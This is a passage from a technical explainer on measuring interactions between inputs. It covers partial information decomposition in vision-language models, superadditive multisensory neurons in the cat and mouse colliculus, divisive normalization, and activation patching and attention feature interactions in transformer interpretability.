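The next step is to find the minimum. When the answer is 1, both inputs are 1. When the answer is 0, each input is 1 in a third of cases. The two inputs can be made always equal without changing these proportions. The second input then adds nothing to the first, so together they provide only 0.311 bits. Synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.311 bits are redundant, and neither input has any unique information.

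The two coins share redundant information even though they are independent, because either one alone can show that the answer is 0.

#### Synergistic information without an interaction

Synergistic information can be present without a positive interaction, and a positive interaction can be present without synergistic information. The next table adds a sum, *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂, and a second version of AND in which the inputs are always equal. The interaction is the second difference at (1, 1), with masked inputs set to zero.

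| Rule | How the inputs occur | Interaction | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | Independently | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | Independently | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | Independently | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | Always equal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of two binary inputs has zero interaction, because changing either input from 0 to 1 raises the output by exactly 1 whatever the value of the other. Yet it has as much synergistic information as exclusive-or. The sum has three possible values and an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. One input provides 0.5 bits, and the remaining bit is available only when both inputs are known. PID measures how well the inputs predict the output, and one input alone predicts the sum poorly.

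The last row is the reverse case. The function is still AND, with an interaction of 1, but the data have changed so that the second input adds no information beyond the first, and there is no synergy.

Unlike an interaction, which is a property of a function at one input relative to a mask, synergistic information is a property of a distribution over many inputs. With a single photograph and question and a fixed reply, nothing varies, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. One advantage of partial information decomposition (PID) is that relabeling the possible answers doesn't affect it. As long as the answers and their probabilities stay the same, it also doesn't depend on the choice between probability and log-odds, which can create or remove an interaction. But PID doesn't show whether the inputs raised or lowered a particular score.

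### What PID has found in vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied PID to 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMBench on general visual reasoning, POPE on whether an object is present, Reefknot on relations between objects, and PMC-VQA on medical images.

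They ran each model with both modalities, the image only and the text only. To mask a modality, they replaced its embeddings with random noise of a similar scale. They then used small neural networks to estimate the four parts from the probabilities of the answer options. This estimate doesn't use the correct answers, so PID describes what determines the model's choice, whether or not the choice is right.

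Synergy was high on MMBench and POPE, while information unique to the text mattered more on Reefknot and PMC-VQA. Model families also differed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an estimated synergy of 1.11 on MMBench, compared with 0.17 for Gemma3-4B, which relied much more on the text.

Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation across the 26 models was about 0.75 on both MMBench and POPE, 0.43 on PMC-VQA and 0.36 on Reefknot, where it wasn't statistically significant. When Xiu and colleagues removed the images, models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy on MMBench and POPE, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74.

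In two LLaVA-1.5 models tracked during training, synergy stayed low while the models learned to align image features with text and rose once they began training on instructions about images. In the finished models, synergy usually jumped at the last layer. This part of the analysis excluded two larger models whose intermediate layers gave no meaningful predictions.

#### Did the models interact or just need the image?

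The results show clearly that some models depend on images much more than others. They are weaker evidence that the modalities interact, because one would also expect an additive model to lose accuracy without the image. As the sum shows, an additive rule can have plenty of synergy.

The multiple-choice format makes this problem worse. The options are part of the text, so masking the text hides what A, B, C and D stand for, and a model given only the image has no basis for choosing a letter. In an example question about a car and its window, all four models shown gave each letter a probability of 0.25 in this condition. Almost anything useful in the image then counts as synergy, because the letters have meaning only when the text is present. This probably helps explain why Xiu and colleagues found so little information unique to vision.

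PID estimates also need care. PID assumes that the prediction from the image alone is an average over the texts that could accompany it, but a model's response to noise need not match that average. In the car example, the estimate for Gemma3-4B assigned 0.57 to the image alone, even though the image had left all four options equally likely. Wenderoth and colleagues compared PID with InterSHAP on their synthetic tasks and obtained a PID synergy of 0.39 for the exclusive-or task and 0.48 for random labels. From those values, an auditor would conclude that the network combined its inputs more on the random labels, where there was nothing to learn, than on the exclusive-or task.

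Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that masking with noise is only an approximation and that their results are correlations, but their rankings held up when they changed how they summarized the embeddings and how they treated low-confidence answers.

#### Keeping the question in place

A second study, *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), found similar patterns in 20 models on six benchmarks, including MMStar and MMMU. It extends the earlier results to more benchmarks and to newer models such as Qwen3-VL, but it uses the same estimator and a similar masking method, so any bias in these methods would probably affect both studies.

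The main part of the study avoids the problem with the answer letters. It examines models that take video, audio and text, and always gives them the question. PID then divides only the information from the video and the audio. Because the model can always interpret the options, either source can be useful alone.

With this design, synergy was low. On questions about music videos that were meant to require both sight and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 1.42 for information unique to the video, 0.65 for information unique to the audio and 0.32 for synergy. Removing the audio reduced accuracy only from 62.0% to 58.0%. The two other models had even less synergy, at 0.21 and 0.22. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for images and text, because the sources and tasks differ. Still, repeating the image experiments with the options left visible would be worthwhile.

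Fang and colleagues also scored each training example to find those on which a model could make better use of its modalities. They then fine-tuned models with more weight on those examples and less on examples that the model answered mainly from the text. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMStar to 64.3%, from 62.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy of Gemma3-12B, which relies heavily on text, fell from 56.2% to 54.3%.

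Fang and colleagues describe the scores for single examples as diagnostic contributions, not true PID values. The scores average to the dataset's totals and can be negative. Each score also depends on which other examples are in the same batch, so the researchers averaged it over 50 random batches. The same photograph, question and reply could still get a different score in a different dataset, which may limit how useful the scores are to an auditor.

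## Superadditive responses in the brain

Neuroscientists have long compared a neuron's response to two stimuli with its response to each one alone. As in the moldy-dish example, there are four conditions: a light, a sound, both or neither. Researchers have also debated for decades how much can be inferred from a superadditive response about the circuit behind it, and the same question arises for artificial networks.

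### Recordings from the cat superior colliculus

The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head toward events. Its deeper layers receive signals from vision, hearing and touch, and many neurons there respond to more than one of these senses.

*Visual, auditory, and somatosensory convergence on cells in superior colliculus results in multisensory integration* (Meredith and Stein, 1986) compares the number of spikes, or electrical pulses, each neuron produced when stimuli from different senses were presented separately and together. Some combinations produced significantly more spikes than the single stimuli did, and others produced significantly fewer. The paper describes the change as more often multiplicative than summative. Most of the multisensory neurons sent signals toward parts of the brainstem and spinal cord that control movement, so their responses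 to combined stimuli could affect what the animal did.

In a later study from Stein's laboratory, *Multisensory Versus Unisensory Integration*, Alvarado, Vaughan and colleagues (2007) recorded from neurons in three anesthetized cats. They projected bars of light onto a screen and played bursts of noise from a speaker, placing both in the region of space to which the neuron responded. They presented each condition eight times in mixed order, at five levels of intensity. Of 48 neurons that responded to both light and sound, 42 fired significantly more to the pair than to the more effective stimulus alone at one or more intensity levels.

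Alvarado and colleagues also paired two lights to test whether any second stimulus would have this effect. The response to a light and a sound together was significantly larger than the stronger single-stimulus response in 55.3% of comparisons and significantly smaller in 1.3%. For two lights, the figures were 5.0% and 18.7%. Adding a second light to a light and a sound raised the average response only from 16.5 to 17.1 spikes. The extra firing therefore depended on combining different senses, not just on adding stimulation.

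### Enhancement is not the same as superadditivity

The figures above compare the joint response with the best single response. The usual measure of enhancement does the same:

$$\text{enhancement} = 100 \times \frac{\text{both} - \text{best single}}{\text{best single}}$$

Suppose a neuron fires 1 spike with no stimulus, 4 with a light, 5 with a sound and 12 with both. Its enhancement is (12 − 5)/5, or 140%. The two single responses add up to 9, so the joint response is 33% above their sum. The second difference is 12 − 4 − 5 + 1 = 4.

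Alvarado and colleagues subtracted the spontaneous rate, which the raw sum counts twice, before comparing responses. In this example, that leaves 3, 4 and 11 spikes, and the excess over the sum rises from 3 to 4, which matches the second difference. Enhancement rises to 175% and the excess rises to 57% of the sum, although the recorded responses have not changed.

If the same neuron fired 8 spikes in response to the pair, its enhancement would still be 60%, but the second difference would be 8 − 4 − 5 + 1 = 0. A neuron can therefore show substantial enhancement without any interaction.

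A real recording from the cat colliculus comes close to this case. Bach, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Pulsed Stimuli Elicit More Robust Multisensory Enhancement than Expected*, describe a neuron with a statistically significant enhancement of 59%. Its response was 17% above the sum, which was not significant (*p* = 0.08). Between 30 and 100 milliseconds after the stimulus began, however, the response was significantly above the sum, by 31%, so whether this neuron counts as superadditive depends on the time window in which spikes are counted.

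Testing for additivity requires summing light-only and sound-only responses, which come from separate trials and have no natural pairing. Alvarado and colleagues formed all 64 possible sums of eight light responses and eight sound responses, drew eight of these sums at random, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the predicted average would vary by chance. They counted a joint response as superadditive only if it was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the prediction. With only eight trials per condition, this test can miss a modest interaction, so "additive" in these studies often means only that the researchers could not detect a departure from the sum.

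Enhancement can occur even in a neuron that never combines its inputs. Colonius and Diederich (2017), in *Measuring multisensory integration*, consider a neuron that responds to whichever stimulus is more effective on each trial. Suppose a light produces 2 or 6 spikes with equal probability and a sound produces 2 or 8, so the averages are 4 and 5. If the light is effective exactly when the sound is not, the larger response is always 6 or 8 and averages 7, which is a 40% enhancement over the sound alone. The researchers propose using this most favorable case as the benchmark instead of the best single average, and they warn that some neurons would then lose their "multisensory" label.

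Superadditivity does rule out this explanation, because the larger of two spike counts can never exceed their sum. Colonius and Diederich do not count picking the larger response as true integration, whereas the second difference would record it as a redundancy.

### Weak stimuli, place and timing

Meredith and Stein found that the percentage enhancement was generally greatest when the single stimuli produced the weakest responses, a pattern neuroscientists call inverse effectiveness. In the experiment by Alvarado and colleagues, average enhancement was 280% at the lowest level of stimulus effectiveness and no more than about 40% at the highest. The pattern appeared in 73% of the multisensory neurons. It makes sense for an animal, since a faint rustle adds much more to a glimpse of a mouse than to a clear view of one.

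Part of this pattern follows from the formula. Suppose a neuron adds its inputs exactly and a sound always contributes 2 spikes. If a light also contributes 2, the pair produces 4 and the enhancement is 100%. If a brighter light contributes 20, the pair produces 22 and the enhancement is 10%. *Nonlinear response speedup in bimodal visual-olfactory object identification* cites a suggestion that inverse effectiveness in behavior may largely be a statistical artifact.

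Comparing the joint response with the sum of the single responses avoids the problem in this example. *Evaluating the Operations Underlying Multisensory Integration in the Cat Superior Colliculus* (Stanford, Quessy and Stein, 2005) made this comparison over a range of intensities. Superadditive responses were common only when the single stimuli were barely strong enough to make the neuron fire. For most stimuli, the joint response was consistent with simple addition. Subadditive responses were uncommon and tended to occur with the most effective stimuli. So the way the responses combine does change, but over a narrower range than one would infer from the enhancement figures.

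Inverse effectiveness can also occur without superadditivity. In *Multisensory integration enhances audiovisual responses in the Mauthner cell*, a study of a neuron that triggers escape in goldfish, the average joint responses were additive or subadditive. Enhancement still fell as the single responses grew, whether the researchers measured it against the best single response or the sum of the single responses.

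A light and a sound that come from the same place at about the same time usually increase a colliculus neuron's response, while large separations in space or time can suppress it. The timing that matters is when the signals reach the neuron, so Alvarado and colleagues sometimes had to start the light 50 milliseconds before the sound because the neuron responded more slowly to the light. The same two stimuli can therefore interact positively, negatively or not at all, depending on their positions and timing.

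### How common superadditivity is

*Superadditivity* (Stanford and Stein, 2006) reports that published estimates of how often superadditivity occurs range from "quite common" to "nonexistent". It argues that there is no general answer, because the frequency depends on how effective each stimulus is on its own.

The choice of stimuli and neurons can also raise an estimate. Bach and colleagues adjusted the contrast of their lights to get weak responses, which favor enhancement, and analyzed only the 19 of 31 neurons that showed it. This was reasonable for studying how enhancement develops over time, but it would be a poor way to find out how many neurons show enhancement.

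Ito, Si and colleagues (2021) surveyed neurons more broadly in *Nonlinear visuoauditory integration in the mouse superior colliculus*. They recorded from 1,281 neurons in eight awake mice while presenting 168 patterns of light and sound that varied in location and intensity. For the 403 neurons that responded to light or showed a later response to sound, they fitted a model that adds a neuron's visual and auditory responses and multiplies the total by a factor that can depend on the sound. The response is superadditive if this factor is above 1 and subadditive if it is below 1. At its highest value, the factor was significantly above 1 in 17% of the neurons and significantly below 1 in 13%.

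These figures can't be compared with the 42 of 48 neurons in cats, because that count was of neurons that showed enhancement and included only neurons already known to respond to both senses.

The mouse results also show why a single label for a neuron can mislead. One neuron was superadditive with sounds of 20 and 30 decibels but subadditive at 40 and 50. Across the recordings, an additive model left a misfit of 0.72. Letting the factor depend on the sound reduced the misfit to 0.17, while letting it depend on the light reduced it only to 0.66. Ito and colleagues suggest that early sound signals alter the circuit before the visual signals arrive. The fit supports this explanation, but they did not block the early signals to test it.

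### When the response is additive

Some joint responses are close to additive. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) describes a recent study in which the frontal cortex of mice added visual and auditory evidence together, which matched the animals' behavior.

The human pupil is another example. Van der Stoep, Van der Smagt and colleagues (2021), in *The additive nature of the human multisensory evoked pupil response*, tested 12 people in each of two experiments. In one, participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed a light or a sound. The pupil's response to both stimuli together was smaller than the sum of its responses to each alone, which looked like a negative interaction. But pressing the button also changes pupil size, and the sum counted the press twice because each single-stimulus trial included one. When the researchers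 subtracted the effect of one press from the sum, the difference disappeared. There was also no difference when people only watched and listened.

This is the same mistake as leaving out the "neither" cell. But the corrected result is only moderately strong evidence that the pupil response is additive. In the first experiment, the data were about three times as likely if the response was additive as if it was not, and in the second the ratio was between 1.6 and 2.8.

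Reaction times in the same sessions gave a different answer. With dark stimuli, people took 249 milliseconds on average to respond to the pair, compared with 285 for the light and 319 for the sound. Some speeding up would happen even if the brain processed the two separately, because a person can respond to whichever signal finishes first. This "race" sets a limit on how often fast responses can occur:

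$$F_{\text{both}}(t) \leq F_{\text{light}}(t) + F_{\text{sound}}(t)$$

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of responses made by time *t*. The participants exceeded the limit in both experiments, so separate processing does not explain their speed, assuming each signal takes as long to process when the two are presented together as it does alone. The senses had apparently interacted somewhere in the brain, even though the pupil responses were additive. An additive result therefore applies only to the measured output and cannot show that the whole system keeps its inputs separate.

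An interaction can also be present when there is no enhancement. *Cross-modal competition*, by Yu, Cuppini and colleagues, discusses colliculus neurons that have had no experience of sights and sounds together. Such a neuron responds no more strongly to a matching pair than to the more effective stimulus alone. If the neuron in the earlier example behaved this way, it would fire 5 spikes to the pair. Its enhancement would be zero, but its second difference would be 5 − 4 − 5 + 1 = −3. Yu and colleagues interpret this behavior as competition between the senses.

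### Brain imaging and pooled signals

Brain imaging and scalp electrodes record the combined activity of many neurons, so a criterion that works for one neuron may fail. Suppose a region contains 45 neurons that respond only to light and 45 that respond only to sound, and each responds with 10 spikes above its resting rate. The total is 450 extra spikes for either stimulus alone and 900 for both together. The combined response is twice the best single response, even though no neuron receives both inputs.

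For this reason, many imaging studies require the joint signal to exceed the sum of the separate signals. *Can you feel what I am saying?* applied this test to speech accompanied by vibrations on the skin. Activity in part of the auditory cortex followed the rhythm of syllables more closely with sound and vibration together than with either alone. Separate groups of neurons could have produced this result, so the researchers also compared the joint measure with the sum and found that it was not significantly higher.

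The stricter test creates the opposite problem, because it can miss superadditive neurons. If the imaginary region also contained ten neurons that each responded with 2 spikes to light, 2 to sound and 8 to both, the totals would be 470, 470 and 980. All ten neurons would be strongly superadditive, yet the pooled response to both would be only 4% above the sum of the separate responses (940), a difference that a noisy measurement could easily miss. If the region contained another ten neurons that each responded with 4 spikes to light, 4 to sound and 4 to both, the positive and negative interactions would cancel exactly, much as opposite signs cancel in the global version of InterSHAP.

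*Nonlinear response speedup in bimodal visual-olfactory object identification* cites a 2005 paper by Laurienti and colleagues as grounds for doubting that results from single neurons apply to the cortex. Stanford, Quessy and Stein found that most joint responses are additive even in the colliculus, so a pooled signal that does not exceed the sum of the separate responses is weak evidence against interaction.

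Some pooled signals are superadditive. *Multisensory integration in the mammalian brain* (Choi, Demir and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaging experiment from 2000 in which pairs of sounds and images produced a superadditive response in the left superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, when their meanings matched, and a subadditive response when they didn't. This is stronger evidence than superadditivity alone, because changing the relationship between the inputs changed the sign of the effect.

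Superadditivity may be easier to detect in patterns of brain activity than in totals. In *Inverted encoding of neural responses to audiovisual stimuli reveals super-additive multisensory enhancement*, the average electrical response at the scalp showed no superadditivity. The researchers then used the pattern of activity to decode whether a stimulus was on the left or the right. From about 150 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, decoding was better for light and sound together than two additive predictions allowed. The results do not conflict, because voltage and ease of decoding are different scales.

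### Divisive normalization

One simple circuit rule can produce many of these patterns. Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011), in *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, propose that each neuron adds its inputs, raises the total to a power, and has its result divided by the activity of the surrounding population:

$$E = d_1 I_1 + d_2 I_2, \qquad R = \frac{E^n}{a^n + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E_j^n}$$

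*I*₁ and *I*₂ are the visual and auditory inputs, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are fixed weights, so *E* is a weighted sum of the inputs. The exponent *n* is usually 2. The constant *a* sets how strong the inputs must be before the response levels off. The last term in the denominator is the average activity of all *N* neurons in the pool, and dividing by it is the "divisive normalization".

For a simple illustration, let both weights be 1, *n* be 2 and *a*² be 200, and suppose that every neuron in the pool receives the same input. Scaling the maximum response to 100 spikes per second gives these results:

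| Strength of each input | One input | Both inputs | Interaction | Both, divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.96 | +0.97 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 88.9 | 97.0 | −80.8 | 0.55 |

With weak inputs, *a*² is much larger than the pool's activity, so the denominator hardly changes and the response is roughly proportional to *E*². Doubling *E* then makes the response four times as large, which is twice the sum of the single responses. The interaction comes from the cross term in the square:

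$$(I_1 + I_2)^2 = I_1^2 + I_2^2 + 2 I_1 I_2$$

With strong inputs, the pool's activity dominates the denominator and grows almost as fast as the numerator, so a second input adds little. Enhancement falls from 294% in the top row to 9% in the bottom row. Although the superadditive response is large as a ratio, it amounts to less than one extra spike per second. The negative interaction at high strength is about 80 times larger in magnitude.

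The exponent determines how superadditive weak responses can be. For two equal inputs, the ratio of the combined response to the sum of the separate responses approaches 2ⁿ/2 as the inputs get weaker, which is 1 when *n* is 1 and 4 when *n* is 3. Ohshiro and colleagues matched the change from superadditive to additive responses in recordings from the cat colliculus with an exponent of 1.5. To explain why two lights have a different effect from a light and a sound, they assume that each sense's signal levels off before it reaches the multisensory neuron, so doubling the light less than doubles the neuron's input.

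#### A prediction about suppression

A neuron with its own built-in ceiling would respond the same way in the table, because every member of the pool receives the same input. The two kinds of neuron would respond differently when a stimulus excites the pool much more than it excites the recorded neuron.

Suppose a light gives the neuron an input of 20 and a sound from another location gives it an input of 2. Each stimulus alone produces an average pool activity of 200, mostly in different neurons, so together they produce about 400. With the same constants, the responses are:

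- light alone: 100 × 400/(200 + 200) = 100
- sound alone: 100 × 4/(200 + 200) = 1
- both: 100 × 484/(200 + 400) ≈ 81

The sound alone excites the neuron slightly, but it reduces the neuron's response to the light. Ohshiro and colleagues also simulated a rival model in which neurons subtract from one another's activity. That model produced suppression only when the second stimulus no longer excited the neuron on its own, so the prediction tests normalization much better than superadditivity does. When they published the normalization model, they had only preliminary recordings to support the prediction.

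#### Weights that change with the input

The model also explains a puzzling result from a part of the monkey brain that combines vision with the sense of balance to detect self-motion. In earlier recordings, a weighted sum of the responses to each sense alone closely matched the response to both together, but the weights changed with the reliability of the visual signal. Ohshiro and colleagues simulated the experiment at three visual strengths. Although the model contains an interaction, weighted sums explained, on average, 96% to 98% of the variation in the model neurons' responses at each strength.

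When *n* is 1, and with some simplifying assumptions, the weight on the balance signal is

$$w_{\text{balance}} = \frac{a + k\,c_{\text{balance}}}{a + k\,(c_{\text{balance}} + c_{\text{vision}})}$$

where *c* is the strength of each signal and *k* is a constant. If *a*, *k* and the balance signal all equal 1, raising the visual strength from 1 to 4 lowers this weight from 2/3 to 1/3. The underlying connection, *d*, stays the same throughout.

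Someone who tested the neuron at only one visual strength could conclude that it adds its inputs with fixed weights. That description would predict responses to new directions of movement quite well but fail when the visual signal weakened. Ohshiro and colleagues acknowledge that other models in which responses level off could also produce the changing weights, so this finding does not favor normalization over those models.

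### Different mechanisms, similar responses

Normalization is one of several mechanisms that can make weak joint responses superadditive. A firing threshold is another. If a neuron needs an input of 10 to fire, one input of 8 produces no response, but two such inputs together make it fire. Stanford, Quessy and Stein point out that a neuron with a threshold and a maximum firing rate could produce roughly the pattern they observed. *Audiovisual integration in the Mauthner cell enhances escape probability and reduces response latency* reproduces the behavior of goldfish with a model neuron that simply accumulates input currents until it fires. *A cellular mechanism for inverse effectiveness in multisensory integration* (Truszkowski, Carrillo and colleagues, 2017) traces inverse effectiveness in tadpoles to signals that combine nonlinearly at the synapses, the connections between neurons.

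Researchers cannot distinguish these mechanisms using only the spike counts from four conditions. In the threshold and normalization models, the neuron first adds its inputs, and the interaction arises only when it converts the total into spikes. A superadditive response shows that the signals interact at or before the point of measurement, but researchers have to examine the circuit itself to learn how.

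Experiments on the cat colliculus temporarily shut down areas of the cortex that send signals to it. The neurons still responded to lights and sounds separately, but their enhanced response to the pair disappeared. Stanford, Quessy and Stein recognized that this result counts against their simple threshold account, which needs only the two sensory inputs. Ohshiro and colleagues did not try to explain the result with normalization, because they intended their model to be general rather than specific to the colliculus. The enhanced response depended on a cortical input that tests with single stimuli would not have revealed.

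## Tracing a joint effect inside an artificial network

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network and overwrite any of them during a run, which is impossible in a living brain. They can therefore investigate whether and where two input sources combine in the network.

Information from two sources can be present in the same place without interacting there. Most language models are transformers, which keep and update a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Components called attention heads copy information between tokens and add it to the stream. If one head adds information from the photograph of the moldy dish and another adds information from the question, the stream contains both, but only as a sum. The interaction occurs later, when a component responds to the combination differently from how it responds to each part.

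### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the model's activity on the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Because the prompts share their language and grammar, the test does not detect components that handle only those.

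The prompt that produces the behavior of interest is called clean, and the comparison prompt is called corrupted. Noising puts corrupted activity into a clean run to see what breaks the behavior, while denoising puts clean activity into a corrupted run to see what restores it.

These two methods can disagree sharply about a joint cause. Suppose one head carries the information that the food is moldy and another that the user wants to serve it. Suppose also that corrupting the heads has the same effect as masking the photograph and the question did, so the score is again 0.05 with neither head clean, 0.10 with only one clean, and 0.90 with both clean.

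Like leave-one-out removal, noising gives each head an effect of 0.80 and counts the interaction of 0.75 twice. Denoising gives each head an effect of 0.05 and leaves the interaction out. To calculate the interaction, a researcher needs four runs: one with neither head clean, one with only the first clean, one with only the second clean, and one with both clean.

Four runs can also show where two inputs combine. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates only when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, denoising finds only the neuron, while noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. They suggest also replacing one word at a time, which makes four runs including the original and fully corrupted prompts.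 The head's output depends only on "Nobel", so the interaction first appears at the neuron.

### The interaction inside a single patch

Even patching one component measures an interaction, because the rest of the model is the other half of the pair. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write it as the familiar second difference:

$$\text{INT} = Y(\text{both clean}) - Y(\text{component clean}) - Y(\text{rest clean}) + Y(\text{neither clean})$$

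*Y* is the model's score, and "rest" means every path that bypasses the component. They prove that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus this interaction. That is why the two effects in the dish example, 0.80 and 0.05, differ by 0.75.

They measured all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an old but well-studied language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompts used three different names, so no name repeated. One head that copies the right name to the output had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked 12th. The interaction was −2.281.

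Conversely, noising ranked nine heads that help detect the repeated name in the top 26, but denoising gave them effects close to zero, because their contribution depends on other heads that were still processing the corrupted prompt. An auditor who used only one ranking would miss part of the mechanism, and which part would depend on the ranking used.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects how much of the interaction a test can reveal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

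$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the rest, and *H̄* is the average curvature of the later layers. The interaction is zero if the later layers only add their inputs, and small if the prompts are nearly identical. On a grammar task whose prompts differ by one word, the noising and denoising rankings of the heads correlated at 0.996. The correlation was 0.51 on the name task and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Close agreement on very similar prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model's components work independently.

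Knowing that a head interacts with the rest of the model does not identify which heads it interacts with. Of four heads that looked like backups for the main name-copying heads, three had almost the same effect whether or not the researchers had corrupted the main heads. Another head, which had little interaction overall, did act as a backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were corrupted. In a test of groups, corrupting all the heads outside the known circuit lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted too.

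The measured joint effect can also depend on the strength of the intervention. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) compares the effect of disabling two rows of weights together in a DNA model with the sum of the effects of disabling each alone. The joint effect exceeded that sum by 2.01 when the researchers disabled the rows completely, but by only 0.05 when they partly suppressed them.

### What linear approximations leave out

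Patching each component separately is slow. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains, *k* components and *n* examples take on the order of *nk* runs. Attribution patching instead estimates every component's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in a component's activity by the gradient of the score:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx (\tilde{x}_i - x_i)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_i}$$

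This formula predicts that patching two components at once will have the sum of their separate effects, so the predicted interaction is zero for every pair, whatever the network does.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built small logic gates that make the consequences easy to calculate. Two heads each output 1 when active and 0 when removed, and *x* is the sum of their outputs. The AND gate outputs max(0, *x* − 1), and the OR gate outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). The table gives the size of each head's effect and adds a gate that outputs *x*/2 for comparison.

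| Gate | Interaction | Noising | Denoising | Gradient with both active | Gradient with neither active | Gradient averaged along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| OR | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Additive | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A gradient from the clean run, where both heads are active, misses both heads of the OR gate. A common improvement, used in integrated gradients, is to average gradients along a path between the corrupted and clean activity. This finds every head here but gives the same results for all three gates. Comparing the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs distinguishes the gates, because a gradient that changes between the runs is a sign of curvature.

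### Separating AND-like from OR-like connections

Chen and colleagues turned this pattern into a method for sorting the connections in a real network. They search for important connections once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do, meaning that the effects of such connections add up.

They checked the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. With AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. With OR connections, removing one did little damage. With ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results are consistent with the labels.

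The labels also fit what the heads do. AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. For example, heads that complete a repeated pattern needed input from both heads that detect duplicates and heads that track the previous token. OR connections almost always came from heads that shared a function and could substitute for one another.

The method's labels depend on thresholds. Suppose a score is 0.05 with neither of two parts, 0.30 with either one and 0.90 with both. Noising one part when both are present lowers the score by 0.60, and denoising one part when neither is present raises it by 0.25. If both effects exceed the threshold, the method labels the connections ADDER, even though the two parts together raise the score by 0.35 more than the sum of their separate effects. Connections into a component that checks whether two inputs match would probably get the same label,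 because both noising and denoising one input change the component's output.

The proportions of the three gate types also varied with the search algorithm. One algorithm found nearly equal numbers of each, while two others found far fewer OR connections. An auditor can use the labels to decide which combinations to test, but they are not a reliable count of a network's joint mechanisms.

### Attention as a comparison between pairs

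An attention head has to decide how much to copy from each token. It computes a query for the token that receives the information and a key for each token that might provide it, and the score for a pair of tokens is the product of the two. Researchers can describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to represent something recognizable, such as "yellow". The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

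$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big)$$

The vectors *u* and *v* are features on the query side and the key side, *a* and *b* are their strengths, and *W* is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. Each term is zero if either of its features is absent, so it equals the second difference of the score for that pair of features if masking a feature sets its strength to zero.

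In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this formula to fill a gap in the company's attribution graphs, which show how much each feature in a model contributes to later ones. To make the contributions add up, the earlier graphs froze attention, treating the amount each head copied as fixed. The graphs could therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally" by copying from the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues write that this missing information made the graphs useless for many prompts.

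Questions that require a comparison show the problem. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the frozen graph showed strong contributions from features on the word "banana", including generic noun features, but these contributions did not explain why the answers differed.

The pair terms did explain them. Banana and yellow together raised the scores of one group of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. Banana and red did the reverse. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

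To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also change the answer. This is good evidence that the comparison affects the answer, although the reported steering changed only the color. A complete four-run test would also change the fruit. If the heads compare the color with the fruit, replacing yellow with red and the banana with a cherry should restore the "Yes".

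A pair's effect on attention depends on the other tokens' scores as well as the pair's contribution to its own token's score, because tokens compete for attention. Suppose a matching pair gives one token a score of 3. If the only other token has a score of 0, the matching token gets 95% of the head's attention. If the other token has a score of 5, the matching token gets 12%, although the pair's contribution has not changed. Kamath and colleagues can see the competing scores but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

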